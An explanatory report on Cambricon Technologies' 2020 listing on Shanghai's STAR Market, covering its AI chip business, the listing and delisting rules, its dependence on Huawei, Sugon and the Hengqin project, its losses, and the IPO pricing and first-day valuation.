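# Cambricon's 2020 IPO on the Shanghai STAR Market

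## The company and the rule that let it list at a loss

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Its shares began trading on 20 July 2020 on the STAR Market, a board for science and technology companies that the Shanghai Stock Exchange had opened a year earlier. Cambricon was four years old and had lost money in each of the three years covered by its published accounts, including 1.18 billion yuan in 2019. Those losses would have disqualified it from listing on mainland China's older stock markets.

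Most of what an outsider can check about the listing is in the prospectus, the legal document in which a company describes its business, accounts and risks to buyers of its shares. Cambricon's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2020) is dated 14 July 2020 and is more than 400 pages long.

### What Cambricon sold

Cambricon is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips but has other firms make them. It sends a finished layout to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which produces the silicon. Firms such as ASE and Amkor then package and test the chips, and a board maker mounts them on cards. Nvidia and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, use the same model. Fabless companies need little manufacturing equipment but many engineers. At the end of 2019, 680 of Cambricon's 858 employees worked in research and development and 26 in sales. Two years earlier, the company had 80 employees in total.

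Cambricon had three product lines, one for each place where AI software runs. An AI processor in a phone has to run on less than about 5 watts, while one in a data centre can use more than 50 but must do far more computation, so one chip cannot serve both.

Cambricon's oldest business line is processor IP licensing, in which customers pay to build its processor designs into their own chips. The customer pays a fixed fee for the design and then a royalty on each chip it sells. Cambricon released three designs, the 1A, 1H and 1M, between 2016 and 2018. HiSilicon was the first large customer, and the designs were used in more than 100 million phones and other devices.

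For data centres Cambricon sells cloud chips, mostly on accelerator cards, which are circuit boards that carry an AI chip and plug into a server. The MLU100 came out in 2018 and the MLU270 in 2019. A third chip, the MLU290, was still in internal testing at the time of the listing. Cambricon meant it for training, the heavy computation that sets a model's parameters from large amounts of data. (Running the finished model is called inference, and takes much less computation per task.)

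The third line is edge chips, for equipment between the phone and the data centre, such as a computer in a shop or factory that analyses data on the spot. Its only product, the MLU220, appeared in November 2019 and had no sales that year.

Cambricon also built computing clusters. It bought servers, storage and network equipment from other firms, fitted them with its own cards, added its own management software and delivered the complete installation to the customer as one project.

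Cambricon's chips are all built on one processor core and one software platform, Neuware, so a program written for one chip should run on the others without much rework. This suits a small company, which could reuse the engineering behind a phone design in a data-centre chip when the phone business shrank.

### Who founded it

Cambricon's technology predates the company. It began in 2008 with a ten-person academic team at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Liao (2020), in *Cambricon Technologies’ Star Market IPO Application Approved*. The team studied the overlap between processor architecture and AI. Two brothers, Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, became its best-known members.

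A neural network repeats a few simple operations an enormous number of times. In its prospectus, Cambricon gave the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that needs about 760 million basic operations to identify a single picture. A general-purpose processor can do this work, but it uses only a small part of its area for arithmetic. A graphics processor has many more arithmetic circuits, but it also has circuits for drawing images and for scientific computing that a neural network never uses. The brothers and their colleagues therefore designed processors that left such circuits out and matched the rest to the operations of neural networks. From 2014 they published a series of these designs under the name DianNao, Chinese for "computer".

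Cambricon's commercial chips follow the same principle and likewise cannot replace ordinary processors outside AI. But they have their own full instruction set, so one chip can handle vision, speech and language, which a circuit hard-wired for a single algorithm could not do.

On 1 February 2016 Chen Tianshi signed an investment agreement to set up the company with an asset-management company that the Institute wholly owned. Chen pledged 630,000 yuan of capital for a 70% stake, and the Institute's company pledged 270,000 yuan for 30%. The district authorities in Beijing issued the business licence on 15 March. Cambricon's *财务报表附注* (2025), the notes to its 2024 accounts, gives the same founding shareholders and date. In April Chen transferred 10% of the company to a partnership for staff shareholders for nothing, because nobody had yet paid in any capital. By the eve of the listing, six later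 capital increases and some transfers had reduced his direct holding to 33.19% and the Institute's to 18.24%. He was still the controlling shareholder, and was also chairman and general manager.

Press profiles usually call Chen Yunji a co-founder too. He was not a founding shareholder, and the prospectus does not list him among the company's nine directors, five supervisors, six senior managers or four core technical staff. He did not own shares either. Cambricon declared that no close relative of these people held any, apart from one supervisor's wife, and Chinese civil law counts a brother as a close relative. The company uses the phrase "founding team" for three other men, Wang Zai, Liu Shaoli and Liu Daofu, all of whom also worked at the Institute.

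Chen Yunji's role was probably scientific. He worked on the research that led to the company, helped start it, and soon returned to academic work. The prospectus lists past directors only from January 2018, so he may have held some position in the first two years. He held no position by the time of the IPO, and public investors were relying on his younger brother.

Chen Tianshi joined the Institute in 2010, took leave in April 2018 to run Cambricon, and left the Institute's staff only in September 2019, about six months before the listing process began. By then the Institute was a large shareholder in Cambricon and had several business ties to it.

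### A board for companies without profits

Until 2019, a company needed a record of profit to list in mainland China. The main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen required three profitable years in a row, with total profit of more than 30 million yuan. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, decided case by case which companies could sell shares. Since it was in effect vouching for them to millions of small investors, past profit was a natural requirement.

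The requirement kept out some weak companies, but also any young company whose costs come years before its sales. Chip designers are a clear example because they pay for engineers, design software and trial production before they have anything to sell. Many Chinese technology companies listed in New York or Hong Kong instead.

Xi Jinping announced the STAR Market, a new Shanghai board, in November 2018, during the trade war with the United States, and it opened on 22 July 2019 with 25 companies. Unlike the older boards, it uses a registration system, under which a company must meet published criteria and disclose its affairs fully, and investors, rather than the authorities, decide what it is worth. The second page of Cambricon's prospectus carries a notice that no decision by the regulator or the exchange is a judgement on the company's profitability or the value of its shares. In exchange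 for the looser entry rule, the board requires individual investors to have at least 500,000 yuan in an account and two years' trading experience.

### The test and how Cambricon passed it

Under the exchange's rule 2.1.2, a company chooses which of several standards it will be judged by. Cambricon chose the second, which has three conditions, none of them about profit.

| Condition | Minimum | Cambricon |
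|---|---|---|
| Expected market value after the offering | 1.5 billion yuan | 25.76 billion yuan |
| Revenue in the latest year | 200 million yuan | 443.9 million yuan (2019) |
| Research spending over three years, as a share of revenue | 15% | 142.9% (2017 to 2019) |

Cambricon had to estimate its market value because no offer price existed when it applied. It based the estimate on the value of comparable listed firms and on what outside investors had recently paid for its shares. In September 2019, a fund tied to China Merchants Bank had invested 800 million yuan for 3.61% of the company, which implies a value of about 22 billion yuan, more than fourteen times the minimum the rule required. After the offer price was set at 64.39 yuan, the company multiplied it by the 400.1 million shares that would exist after the sale and reported a market value of 25.76 billion yuan in its issue announcement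 in the China Securities Journal (2020).

Cambricon also easily met the research condition. It had spent 813.0 million yuan on research in three years, or 142.9% of its 568.8 million in revenue. A company with those sales needed to spend only 85 million. Research spending fell from 381% of revenue in 2017 to 205% in 2018 and 122% in 2019, even though the annual amount rose from about 30 million yuan to 543 million, because sales grew even faster. Either heavy research spending or low sales can produce a high ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show which is the cause.

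Revenue was the only condition that Cambricon could realistically have failed. Its 2018 revenue of 117.0 million yuan would have been too low, but the jump in 2019 made the company eligible.

The test does not measure whether the jump in revenue would last. A year's revenue counts in full even if it comes from only two customers, or from buyers who have finished their project and won't return. Sales to companies with ties to the seller count as much as any others. Research spending counts toward the ratio whether or not it has produced chips that people want to buy. The standard identifies companies that investors value highly, that do a lot of research and that have begun to sell. It was not meant to identify sound businesses, and under a registration system readers of the prospectus have to judge soundness for themselves.

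### From application to first trade

A STAR Market application goes first to the exchange and then to the national regulator. Cambricon applied in early 2020, using its audited accounts for 2019. The exchange's reviewers then sent written questions, which the company and its sponsor, the investment bank CITIC Securities, had to answer in writing. Most of the scrutiny in a registration system happens in this correspondence, because reviewers can press a company to disclose more even when they have no grounds to refuse its application.

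The exchange's listing committee approved the application on 2 June. The CSRC agreed to register the offering on 23 June, a date recorded in a later notice on the release of restricted shares, Cambricon's *首次公开发行部分限售股上市流通公告* (2023). The sale itself was quick:

- On 30 June the company published its preliminary prospectus and called for bids from institutions.
- On 3 July the institutions submitted their bids, and the company and its banks set the price on 6 July.
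- On 8 July institutions and individuals subscribed for the shares, and those who received an allotment paid on 10 July.
- On 14 July the final prospectus appeared.
- On 20 July trading began, 48 days after the committee's approval.

The final prospectus came out four days after the buyers had paid. The preliminary version had been public since 30 June, but investors had only eight days to study its several hundred pages before subscribing.

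### The delisting rule

Loss-making companies can list on the STAR Market, but they can also be delisted. In its prospectus, Cambricon warned that it could not promise a profit in the next few years and that its shares might face delisting. It cited rule 12.4.2, which has two financial triggers. The first is a net loss, counted either before or after one-off items, combined with annual revenue below 100 million yuan. The second is negative net assets, meaning that the company owes more than it owns. The older boards' procedures for suspending a failing company's shares and later restoring them do not apply on the STAR Market, where a company that meets the standard for termination loses its listing directly.

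Cambricon was unlikely to set off the second trigger, because its net assets were 4.36 billion yuan at the end of 2019 and the offering would raise them to about 6.85 billion. The revenue trigger was a more practical concern. Sales in 2019 were more than four times the minimum, but 2018 sales would have cleared it by only 17 million yuan, and 2017 sales, at 7.8 million, would have fallen far short.

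Like the entry rule, the exit rule does not require a profit. A company that listed with the minimum revenue of 200 million yuan could lose almost half its sales and stay listed. It could make losses indefinitely, provided it kept revenue above 100 million yuan and raised new capital before its net assets ran out.

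## What the prospectus disclosed about Huawei, other customers and losses

Cambricon qualified for the STAR Market based on its 2019 sales. Its prospectus disclosed that Huawei, the customer behind nearly all its earlier sales, had by then switched to its own designs, and that a single local-government project supplied most of the new revenue. The prospectus also reported three years of losses, which varied so widely that readers have to break them down to see the trend.

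### How the Huawei business worked

A phone's main chip combines many modules, including a general-purpose processor, a graphics processor and a modem. HiSilicon designs such chips for Huawei's phones under the name Kirin. In 2017 it licensed the Cambricon 1A design and built it into its flagship chip as the module for AI tasks. In 2018 it did the same with a dual-core version of the 1H. These flagship chips were the Kirin 970 and 980, according to Wu in *Huawei's previous partner Cambricon to become China's first AI chip stock*. 杨 (2020) reported in *AI芯片独角兽寒武纪看点多* that Huawei's Mate 10 and Mate 20 phones carried Cambricon's technology.

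Cambricon quoted its customer's marketing claims about performance. The customer said the chip with the 1A handled AI tasks more than 25 times as fast as a four-core general-purpose processor, with 50 times the energy efficiency. It also said a phone using that chip could recognise 2,005 pictures a minute, and that the chip with the 1H could recognise 4,500. The speed and efficiency comparisons are with an ordinary processor, not a rival AI design.

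The fixed part of the licence fee was due in stages between the design passing the customer's acceptance tests and the finished product shipping. Customers then paid royalties at the end of each quarter, at a rate that depended on how many units they had sold so far. Cambricon had almost nothing to manufacture or deliver, so its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of sales) was 99.9% in 2018.

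| Million yuan | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to HiSilicon | 7.7 | 114.3 | 63.7 |
| Total revenue | 7.8 | 117.0 | 443.9 |
| HiSilicon's share | 98% | 98% | 14% |

Other licensees paid very little: 2.4 million yuan between them in 2018 and 5.1 million in 2019. As a business, phone licensing was Huawei.

Liang Jun, Cambricon's chief technology officer, spent 17 years at Huawei and HiSilicon before joining in 2017. Cambricon paid him 3.7 million yuan in 2019, more than three times what it paid Chen Tianshi.

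### Why HiSilicon left

From 2018 HiSilicon developed its own AI processors, using a design that Wu identifies as DaVinci. Cambricon gave this as the main reason its licensing revenue fell 41% in 2019. It wrote in one passage that HiSilicon had ended the cooperation, and in another that the two companies had reached no new agreement. The second wording fits the fee structure better, because a customer that stops licensing new designs still owes royalties on phones that use the old ones. This is probably why HiSilicon paid 63.7 million yuan in 2019, when it was already moving to its own processor.

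Licensing revenue then fell to 3.2 million yuan in the first quarter of 2020, down 77% from a year earlier. Cambricon expected 5.0 to 5.5 million yuan for the first half, at least 82% less than in the first half of 2019.

Cambricon's licensing business had already been shrinking for more than a year when the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Huawei on 15 May 2020. These required HiSilicon to obtain a licence to have chips made with American design software or equipment. The restrictions therefore could not have started the split with Huawei, and Cambricon did not name them as a cause. The brokerage 国金证券 (2020) saw them as an opportunity for Cambricon.

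HiSilicon was hard to replace because only a firm that designs its own phone chips can use a licensed processor module, and most Chinese phone makers bought finished chips from others. A firm that can design a flagship phone chip may well be able to design the AI module too, as HiSilicon did. Cambricon had a newer design, the 1M, but its licensing revenue still came mainly from the 1A and 1H. It admitted that most chip makers had no large-scale need for a module as powerful as the largest version of the 1M. Arm, Cadence and the Israeli firm CEVA were selling competing designs.

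The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2020) quoted Zhang Xiang, an analyst at CCID Consulting, who advised Cambricon to work with leading firms in several industries and avoid depending too much on one customer in any of them. By then Huawei, the former customer, was also a rival in Cambricon's newer markets. The Ascend 910, made by Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, competed with the MLU290, the data-centre chip that Cambricon hoped to sell in volume from 2021.

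### Where the 2019 revenue came from

Cambricon brought in several times the lost licence fees from other sources, mostly by selling computing clusters. Five customers accounted for 95.4% of its 2019 revenue. The rounded amounts in the table are calculated from percentages in the prospectus and the customer ranking that 杨 reported.

| Customer | What it bought | Million yuan | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
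| Commerce bureau of Hengqin New Area, Zhuhai | Computing cluster | 207.1 | 47% |
| Xi'an Fengdong Yixiang Technology Services | Computing cluster | about 81 | 18% |
| Sugon | Accelerator cards | 63.8 | 14% |
| HiSilicon | Processor licences | 63.7 | 14% |
| Shanghai brain-science research centre | Computing cluster | about 8 | 2% |
| All others | Various | about 20 | 5% |

The computing platform in Hengqin, a development zone in the southern city of Zhuhai, had two phases. In the first, the server maker Sugon acted as general contractor and bought 63.4 million yuan of products from Cambricon. In the second, the zone's commerce bureau bought directly from Cambricon through single-source procurement, without inviting competing bids. Together the two phases brought in 270.5 million yuan, or 60.9% of Cambricon's revenue for the year.

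The prospectus lists Sugon as a separate risk because it was a related party and bought 80.9% of the cloud chips and cards that Cambricon sold in 2019. The two risks largely concern the same sales, since Sugon's card purchases came to 63.8 million yuan, almost exactly the amount that Cambricon sold to it for the first phase at Hengqin. Sugon therefore bought the cards for one project rather than for its general server range, and it had no evident reason to buy more once that project was complete.

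Unrelated buyers of cloud chips and cards, including the server maker Inspur and the cloud provider Kingsoft Cloud, spent 15.0 million yuan in total in 2019, about 3% of Cambricon's revenue. This is the best measure of what its data-centre products could earn on the open market that year. Cambricon said new customers take a long time to win because they test the cards, certify them in their servers and move their software over before ordering in quantity. Nvidia's V100 dominated the market at the time, and in May 2020 Nvidia announced a much faster successor, the A100.

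The cluster business had no steady flow of orders either. When the prospectus appeared, Cambricon had only one sizeable cluster order, worth 185.7 million yuan before tax, for a second batch of equipment and software for the second phase at Hengqin. That order might be delayed because the zone had not finished the machine rooms. Cambricon expected cluster revenue of only 0.1 to 0.2 million yuan for the first half of 2020, compared with about 296 million in 2019. It still forecast higher total revenue for 2020, so the forecast depended heavily on the second half.

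Clusters also have lower margins than licences, because much of their price covers servers and storage from other manufacturers. The company's gross margin fell to 68.2% in 2019, as revenue grew by 279% and gross profit by about 159%.

Cambricon still depended on a few customers after its listing. Its five largest accounted for 88.7% of revenue in 2025, according to a comparison of AI companies in 云天励飞 (2026).

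### The Institute's part

The Institute of Computing Technology, where Cambricon's research began, was involved in much of this business. It had signed a cooperation agreement with the Hengqin authorities for the computing platform, and its parent body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, paid for the first phase. The Institute's asset-management company was the largest shareholder in Sugon, which built the first phase, and the second-largest shareholder in Cambricon, which supplied the AI cards.

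Sales of this kind are weak evidence that Cambricon could beat Nvidia in an open tender. Cambricon nearly acknowledged this when it listed Hengqin among the risks of its cooperation with the Institute and warned that its business could suffer if it did not get better at finding customers. The sales were not necessarily improper, though. A public research body may reasonably want to use technology it helped create, and the zone had a practical reason to keep the same supplier for the second phase, because software written for one maker's chips must be reworked to run on another's.

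Cambricon also relied on the Institute for technology. The Institute had granted it a permanent and exclusive licence to a set of patents on AI processors. Cambricon used one group of these patents, covering how a processor moves data, in the 1A, the 1H and the MLU100. The 1A and 1H earned most of its licensing revenue. Cambricon stated that the patents did not involve its core technology, which is a fairer description of its later chips, in which it reported using none of them. It had also hired the Institute to write part of the code for BANG, the programming language for its chips, and had the right to use the results commercially.

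Some of the Institute's employees worked part-time for Cambricon, mainly in research. At the end of 2019 there were roughly 27 of them, equal to about 4% of Cambricon's research staff. Cambricon paid them, while the Institute continued to pay their social insurance. None was a director, senior manager or core technical employee, so losing them would probably have been only an inconvenience. A break with the Institute would have been more serious, given its links to the largest project.

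### Taking the losses apart

Cambricon lost 381 million yuan in 2017, 41 million in 2018 and 1,179 million in 2019. On their own, these figures overstate both how close the company came to breaking even in 2018 and how badly it did in 2019.

Most of the 2019 loss came from 944 million yuan of share-based payment, the non-cash accounting cost of shares that Cambricon gave its staff through two partnerships. Many companies spread this cost over the years that employees must stay to keep their shares. Cambricon required no minimum period of service, so it recorded the full cost in 2019, much of it in the last quarter. An earlier round of awards had increased the 2017 loss in the same way.

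Other one-off items, which include government subsidies, reduced Cambricon's losses. Their total can be calculated from the company's published figures, assuming it counted all share-based payment as one-off.

| Million yuan | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 380.7 | 41.0 | 1,179.0 |
| Share-based payment included in it | 364.0 | 0.2 | 943.8 |
| Other one-off items (net gain) | 12.1 | 131.0 | 141.5 |
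| Adjusted net loss | 28.9 | 171.9 | 376.7 |

The adjusted net loss, which excludes share awards and one-off gains, grew every year. It was six times as large in 2018 as in 2017, and it more than doubled in 2019. The unadjusted 2018 result looked good because the company had 131 million yuan of one-off gains and almost no share awards that year. Operating cash flow, which share awards do not affect, also worsened, from an outflow of 24 million yuan in 2017 to 55 million in 2018 and 202 million in 2019.

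The adjusted loss fell from 147% of revenue in 2018 to 85% in 2019, an encouraging sign for a young company. But research spending rose by about 303 million yuan in 2019 and gross profit by only about 186 million, so the gap between them widened. Cambricon expected a considerably larger adjusted loss in 2020 and forecast a net loss of 210 to 230 million yuan for the first half alone.

The adjusted loss is a good guide to the trend, but it understates the full cost of running the business because it leaves out shares given to engineers. Those shares are part of the cost of employing them, and they reduce other shareholders' stakes in the company. Cambricon warned that further awards might delay its first profit.

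Cambricon reported an accumulated deficit of 855 million yuan at the end of 2019, less than it had lost in that year alone. When it converted itself into a joint-stock company in November 2019, it cancelled 747 million yuan of past losses against capital that investors had paid in. This is a normal step in such a conversion, and Cambricon explained it. Without the cancellation, the deficit would have been about 1.6 billion yuan.

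### How the disclosure improved

The first draft, which became public in March 2020, was much less open about Huawei. It identified Cambricon's largest customer of 2017 and 2018 only as "Company A", and Sugon as "Company B", a related party. 杨 had to infer from Cambricon's website that the phone customer was Huawei. The draft named HiSilicon as a competitor entering the market, but not as the customer that had provided almost all of Cambricon's business.

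In a revised draft, written after Nvidia's announcement in mid-May, Cambricon named HiSilicon and Sugon as customers and gave the sales to each. The first risk it listed was still only a general remark that its products and business model were uncertain. In the final version, Cambricon explained there that HiSilicon had ended the cooperation, that card sales depended on Sugon, and that Hengqin was the only sizable cluster order.

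The exchange's reviewers probably prompted these changes. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2019) reported in *上交所就科创板发行上市审核问询回复进展情况答记者问* that, in the board's first months, it had sent first-round letters to 86 applicants, averaging more than 40 questions each. It attributed the number partly to the poor quality of the prospectuses. The exchange publishes the questions and answers, including explanations that only the reviewers would have seen under the old system. The sponsoring bank must check the applicant's answers and describe how it did so. An applicant therefore has good reason to name a customer that any journalist could identify.

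By July the prospectus disclosed the most important points well. The loss of HiSilicon as a customer, the reliance on Sugon and Hengqin, and the forecast for the first half of 2020 all appeared before the table of contents. Less helpfully, Cambricon put the 60.9% figure for Hengqin under the heading about the Institute, far from the risk on customer concentration, and did not point out that Sugon's purchases and the first phase at Hengqin were nearly the same sum. The business chapter still referred to HiSilicon as "a well-known domestic chip design company".

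Clear disclosure did not guarantee that people took it in. On 10 July, the day the buyers paid for their shares, 中国电子报 reported that phone licensing brought in most of Cambricon's revenue, although it had brought in only 15% in 2019.

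## Pricing, the capital raised and the first-day valuation

Institutions bid for Cambricon's shares on 3 July 2020, three days after the preliminary prospectus appeared. Their bids determined the price for all buyers, because the public could apply for shares only at the resulting price.

### How the bids became a price

Each bid named a price and a number of shares. In all, 344 institutions, mostly fund managers, insurers and brokers, bid through 4,778 accounts at prices from 43.50 to 74.98 yuan. Cambricon and its four underwriting banks, led by CITIC Securities, then went through the bids in three steps:

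- They rejected 78 accounts whose owners were ineligible or had not sent in the right documents.
- They ranked the other bids by price and removed the highest until at least 10% of the shares bid for had gone. This took out 585 accounts, including every bid above 64.53 yuan and some at exactly 64.53.
- They worked out the median and the weighted average of the remaining bids, once for all institutions and once for public funds and pension funds alone. The lowest of the four results was 64.44 yuan, and they set the price just under it, at 64.39.

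The second step discourages institutions from bidding a high price they do not expect to pay, and it means a bidder can miss out by going too high as well as too low. To qualify for shares, an institution had to bid at least 64.39 yuan and no more than 64.53, a range of 0.14 yuan. Of the 4,700 eligible accounts, 4,078 bid within that range. So many bidders tied at 64.53 that the banks had to separate them by bid size and then by arrival time, down to the millisecond.

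Hundreds of institutions bid within 0.2% of one another for shares in Cambricon, a loss-making chip designer. Independent valuations would not have been that close. The institutions were probably trying to guess one another's bids, perhaps with the same hints from the banks, so the price of 64.39 yuan is poor evidence of what they thought the company was worth.

Demand is just as hard to gauge. Qualifying bids came to 33.8 billion shares, about 1,270 times the number first set aside for institutions. But bidders paid nothing until they knew their allotment, so they could safely ask for far more than they wanted.

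### Who could buy

Cambricon sold 40.1 million new shares, 10.02% of the enlarged company, and no existing shareholder sold any. The size of the offering reflects the exchange's rules, which normally required a company to offer at least 25% of its shares to the public, but only 10% if it had more than 400 million shares. Cambricon had 360 million shares before the sale and 400.1 million after it, so it qualified for the 10% minimum and sold only slightly more than that.

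Four strategic buyers took 17.7% of the offering, according to the China Securities Journal announcement. Strategic buyers receive a reserved allotment in return for holding their shares for a fixed period.

| Strategic buyer | Shares | Million yuan | Lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midea Holding, parent of the appliance maker | 3,106,072 | 200.0 | 12 months |
| OPPO, a phone maker | 1,553,036 | 100.0 | 12 months |
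| Lenovo (Beijing), a computer maker | 1,242,428 | 80.0 | 12 months |
| CITIC Securities Investment, a subsidiary of the sponsor | 1,203,000 | 77.5 | 24 months |

Midea, OPPO and Lenovo qualified as large companies with a strategic relationship with Cambricon, and all three signed cooperation memoranda with it between 29 June and 2 July, just before the bidding. The published summaries contain no orders or amounts. OPPO's, for example, says that the two companies will "actively explore" uses for Cambricon's chips. OPPO would have been a natural replacement for Huawei as a licensee, but this wording does not commit it to license anything.

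Lenovo had the strongest connection to Cambricon. It had bought the company's products in 2019, and two of its affiliates together already owned 2.4% of Cambricon, according to checks by the underwriters and their lawyers.

The exchange required the sponsor's subsidiary to buy shares in the offering, so that the sponsoring bank would lose money if it overpriced the company. For an offering of between 2 and 5 billion yuan, the subsidiary had to take 3% of the shares, up to a limit of 100 million yuan.

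Of the remaining 33.0 million shares, 26.6 million were initially allocated to other institutions and 6.4 million to the public. If the public applied for more than 100 times its allocation, 10% of the 33.0 million would move from the institutions to the public. Popular STAR Market offerings usually passed that threshold easily, so the public probably ended up with about 9.7 million shares and the institutions with 23.3 million.

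To enter the lottery for Cambricon shares, members of the public had to hold an average of at least 10,000 yuan of Shanghai-listed shares. Each winning number entitled its holder to buy 500 Cambricon shares for 32,195 yuan.

### The money and its planned uses

The sale raised 2,582 million yuan. After 84 million in costs, of which 64 million went to the banks, Cambricon received 2,498 million. It had planned in its prospectus to spend more than that.

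| Planned use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| New cloud chip and system for training AI models | 699.7 |
| New cloud chip and system for running finished models | 600.2 |
| New edge chip and system | 600.7 |
| Working capital | 900.0 |
| Total | 2,800.6 |

Each chip project was to take three years. The shortfall in proceeds was 303 million yuan, and Cambricon would have needed a price of about 72 yuan per share to avoid it.

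The largest item, working capital, had the weakest justification. At the end of 2019 Cambricon had 383 million yuan in cash and another 3.9 billion in short-term bank products, mainly structured deposits, whose interest depends partly on a market price such as an exchange rate. It did not urgently need cash for daily business, but it had a long research programme to pay for, and a listing is a good time for a loss-making company to build up reserves.

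### From 22 billion yuan to 85 billion

Private investors had already valued Cambricon twice in 2019. In September they paid 14,964.85 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. The company then had 1,480,134 yuan of registered capital, so the price implied a value of 22.15 billion yuan. Cambricon later converted that capital into 360 million shares, which means the September investors had paid the equivalent of 61.5 yuan a share. The same calculation gives 46.7 yuan a share for the January round.

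The price-to-sales ratio in the table is Cambricon's market value divided by its 2019 revenue, a common measure for companies without profits. Every row uses the same revenue, so only changes in market value affect the ratio.

| | Yuan per share | Value (billion yuan) | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 funding round | 46.7 | 15.6 | 35 |
| September 2019 funding round | 61.5 | 22.15 | 50 |
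| Offer price, July 2020 | 64.39 | 25.76 | 58 |
| First trade, 20 July 2020 | 250.00 | 100.0 | 225 |
| First close, 20 July 2020 | 212.40 | 85.0 | 191 |

The offer price was less than 5% above what the September investors had paid. That is a small premium for shares that most buyers could sell on the first day, whereas the private investors had to wait at least another year. But the news since September had been mixed. Cambricon had booked its large cluster sales, while the loss of HiSilicon had become clear and Nvidia had announced the A100.

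The offer price looked high relative to listed companies. Cambricon and its banks compared it with five firms whose valuation ratios averaged 34.5, and warned buyers that the shares might fall. The average means little, though, because the ratios ranged from 4 for Inspur Software to 66 for Montage Technology, which makes memory-interface chips. None of the five had a business much like Cambricon's.

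### The first day

On 20 July the shares opened at 250 yuan and closed at 212.40, a gain of 230% on the offer price. Anyone who bought at the opening price was down 15% by the close. An investor who had won 500 shares in the IPO lottery was up 74,000 yuan.

A rise of this size was possible because the STAR Market sets no price limits for a new share's first five trading days. On the older boards at the time, a new share could rise by no more than 44% on its first day and 10% on each day after that, so Cambricon would have needed ten trading days to reach 212.40 yuan.

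There were also very few shares to buy. The 360 million existing shares were locked up for at least a year, as were those of the strategic buyers. That left at most 33.0 million shares, or 8.2% of the company. A second lottery selected a tenth of the accounts belonging to public funds, pension funds, insurers and some foreign investors, and the selected accounts had to keep their shares for six months. The tradable float was therefore between 30 and 33 million shares, worth about 2 billion yuan at the offer price. Trading in roughly 8% of the shares set the valuation of the whole company, and the owners of the rest could not sell even if they thought the price was far too high.

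Demand was unusually strong that month. The American restrictions on Huawei in May had made investors keen on Chinese chip companies, and Cambricon was the first AI chip designer they could buy on a mainland exchange. Four days before Cambricon's listing, SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had debuted on the STAR Market and closed at about three times its offer price.

However, large first-day gains were normal on the STAR Market. Its first 25 companies rose by an average of about 140% when it opened in July 2019. A rise of that size would have taken Cambricon to about 155 yuan. By this rough measure, well over half of its gain was what investors might have expected from any new STAR Market share, and the rest reflected the company's appeal and market sentiment in July 2020.

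### Did Cambricon lose 5.9 billion yuan?

Cambricon sold its new shares for 2.58 billion yuan, and they were worth 8.52 billion yuan at the first day's close. The difference of 5.9 billion yuan is not necessarily money that the company lost by pricing its shares too low.

Cambricon very probably could not have sold all 40.1 million shares at the first-day closing price of 212.40 yuan. That price came from trading in a smaller number of shares, among buyers who knew that hardly any more were available. Selling the whole offering at that price would have required investors to put in more than three times what the IPO raised. No institution had bid above 74.98 yuan, and selling at that price would have raised only another 425 million yuan.

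The bids are not conclusive either, since the rules penalised high bids and some institutions would surely have paid more than they offered. Once the bids were in, Cambricon could have raised the price by only 0.05 yuan, to the lowest of the four averages, which was the practical ceiling. That would have earned it about an extra 2 million yuan. A freer auction would probably have raised more than 2.58 billion yuan, though far less than 8.52 billion. Most of whatever Cambricon gave up was due to this pricing system.

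The low price benefited the sponsor, whose subsidiary had a paper gain of 178 million yuan by the close of the first day, nearly three times the fees shared by all four banks. The subsidiary could not sell its shares for two years. Requiring a bank to invest discourages it from pricing a company too high, but also gives it a reason to set the price too low.

### The case for the price

On 7 July, the day before the public could apply, the brokerage Sinolink Securities (国金证券) published a detailed case for buying. Its analysts expected the world market for AI chips in data centres to grow by 36% a year until 2024, and the market for chips in edge equipment and devices by 55%. Cambricon had about 1.2% of the Chinese market in 2019, and the analysts thought its share could reach 3%.

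The software platform shared by all of the company's chips was considered a technical strength. Cambricon's MLU270 card also nearly matched the peak speed of Nvidia's T4, a card for running trained models, at 128 trillion simple operations a second compared with 130 trillion.

The American restrictions were the third part of the argument. The analysts doubted that HiSilicon would get a licence to keep making its Ascend AI chips, and thought that Cambricon might take over some of that business, even within Huawei's own supply chain. This was plausible, but Cambricon was also vulnerable to American restrictions because it relied on TSMC for manufacturing and on the American firms Synopsys and Cadence for design software. The analysts themselves warned that the American government might add Cambricon to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American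 technology.

| Million yuan | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue | 607 | 830 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Forecast net profit or loss | −512 | −382 | −263 | 324 |

The analysts used these forecasts to set a one-year target of 150 yuan a share, 50 times their expected 2022 revenue per share. The multiple is the weakest part of the note. They supported it with the early price-to-sales ratios of Amazon, Tesla, Google and Nvidia, which averaged between 14 and 45. All four are famous successes, and the highest figure, Amazon's, comes from the internet bubble of the late 1990s. They also justified the multiple partly by the shortage of tradable shares, and expected the multiple to fall as the lock-ups ended.

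The shares closed their first day at 212.40 yuan, 42% above even this optimistic target. That price was about 262 times the profit per share that the brokerage forecast for 2023, compared with 80 times at the offer price.

### The case against it

The same note contained much of the case against the price. According to the note, the market expected fast growth in both sales and profit, but profit would be hard to achieve in the short and medium term. It forecast three more years of losses, and 2020 revenue near the bottom of the 600 to 900 million yuan range that Cambricon had given the exchange's reviewers.

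They also doubted that the cluster business, which had produced most of the 2019 revenue, would last. It had few orders, and it put Cambricon in competition with Inspur, Lenovo and Sugon, the server makers that the company needed as customers for its cards.

Nvidia was a bigger obstacle. The brokerage estimated that more than 80% of the accelerators in data centres used Nvidia's processors. Customers also had years of software written for those processors. Catching up in hardware would be expensive too, and Cambricon had a far smaller business to fund it. The masks used to print a single chip design cost about $4.6 million for the manufacturing process behind the MLU270, and $11 million for the newer one that the MLU290 needed.

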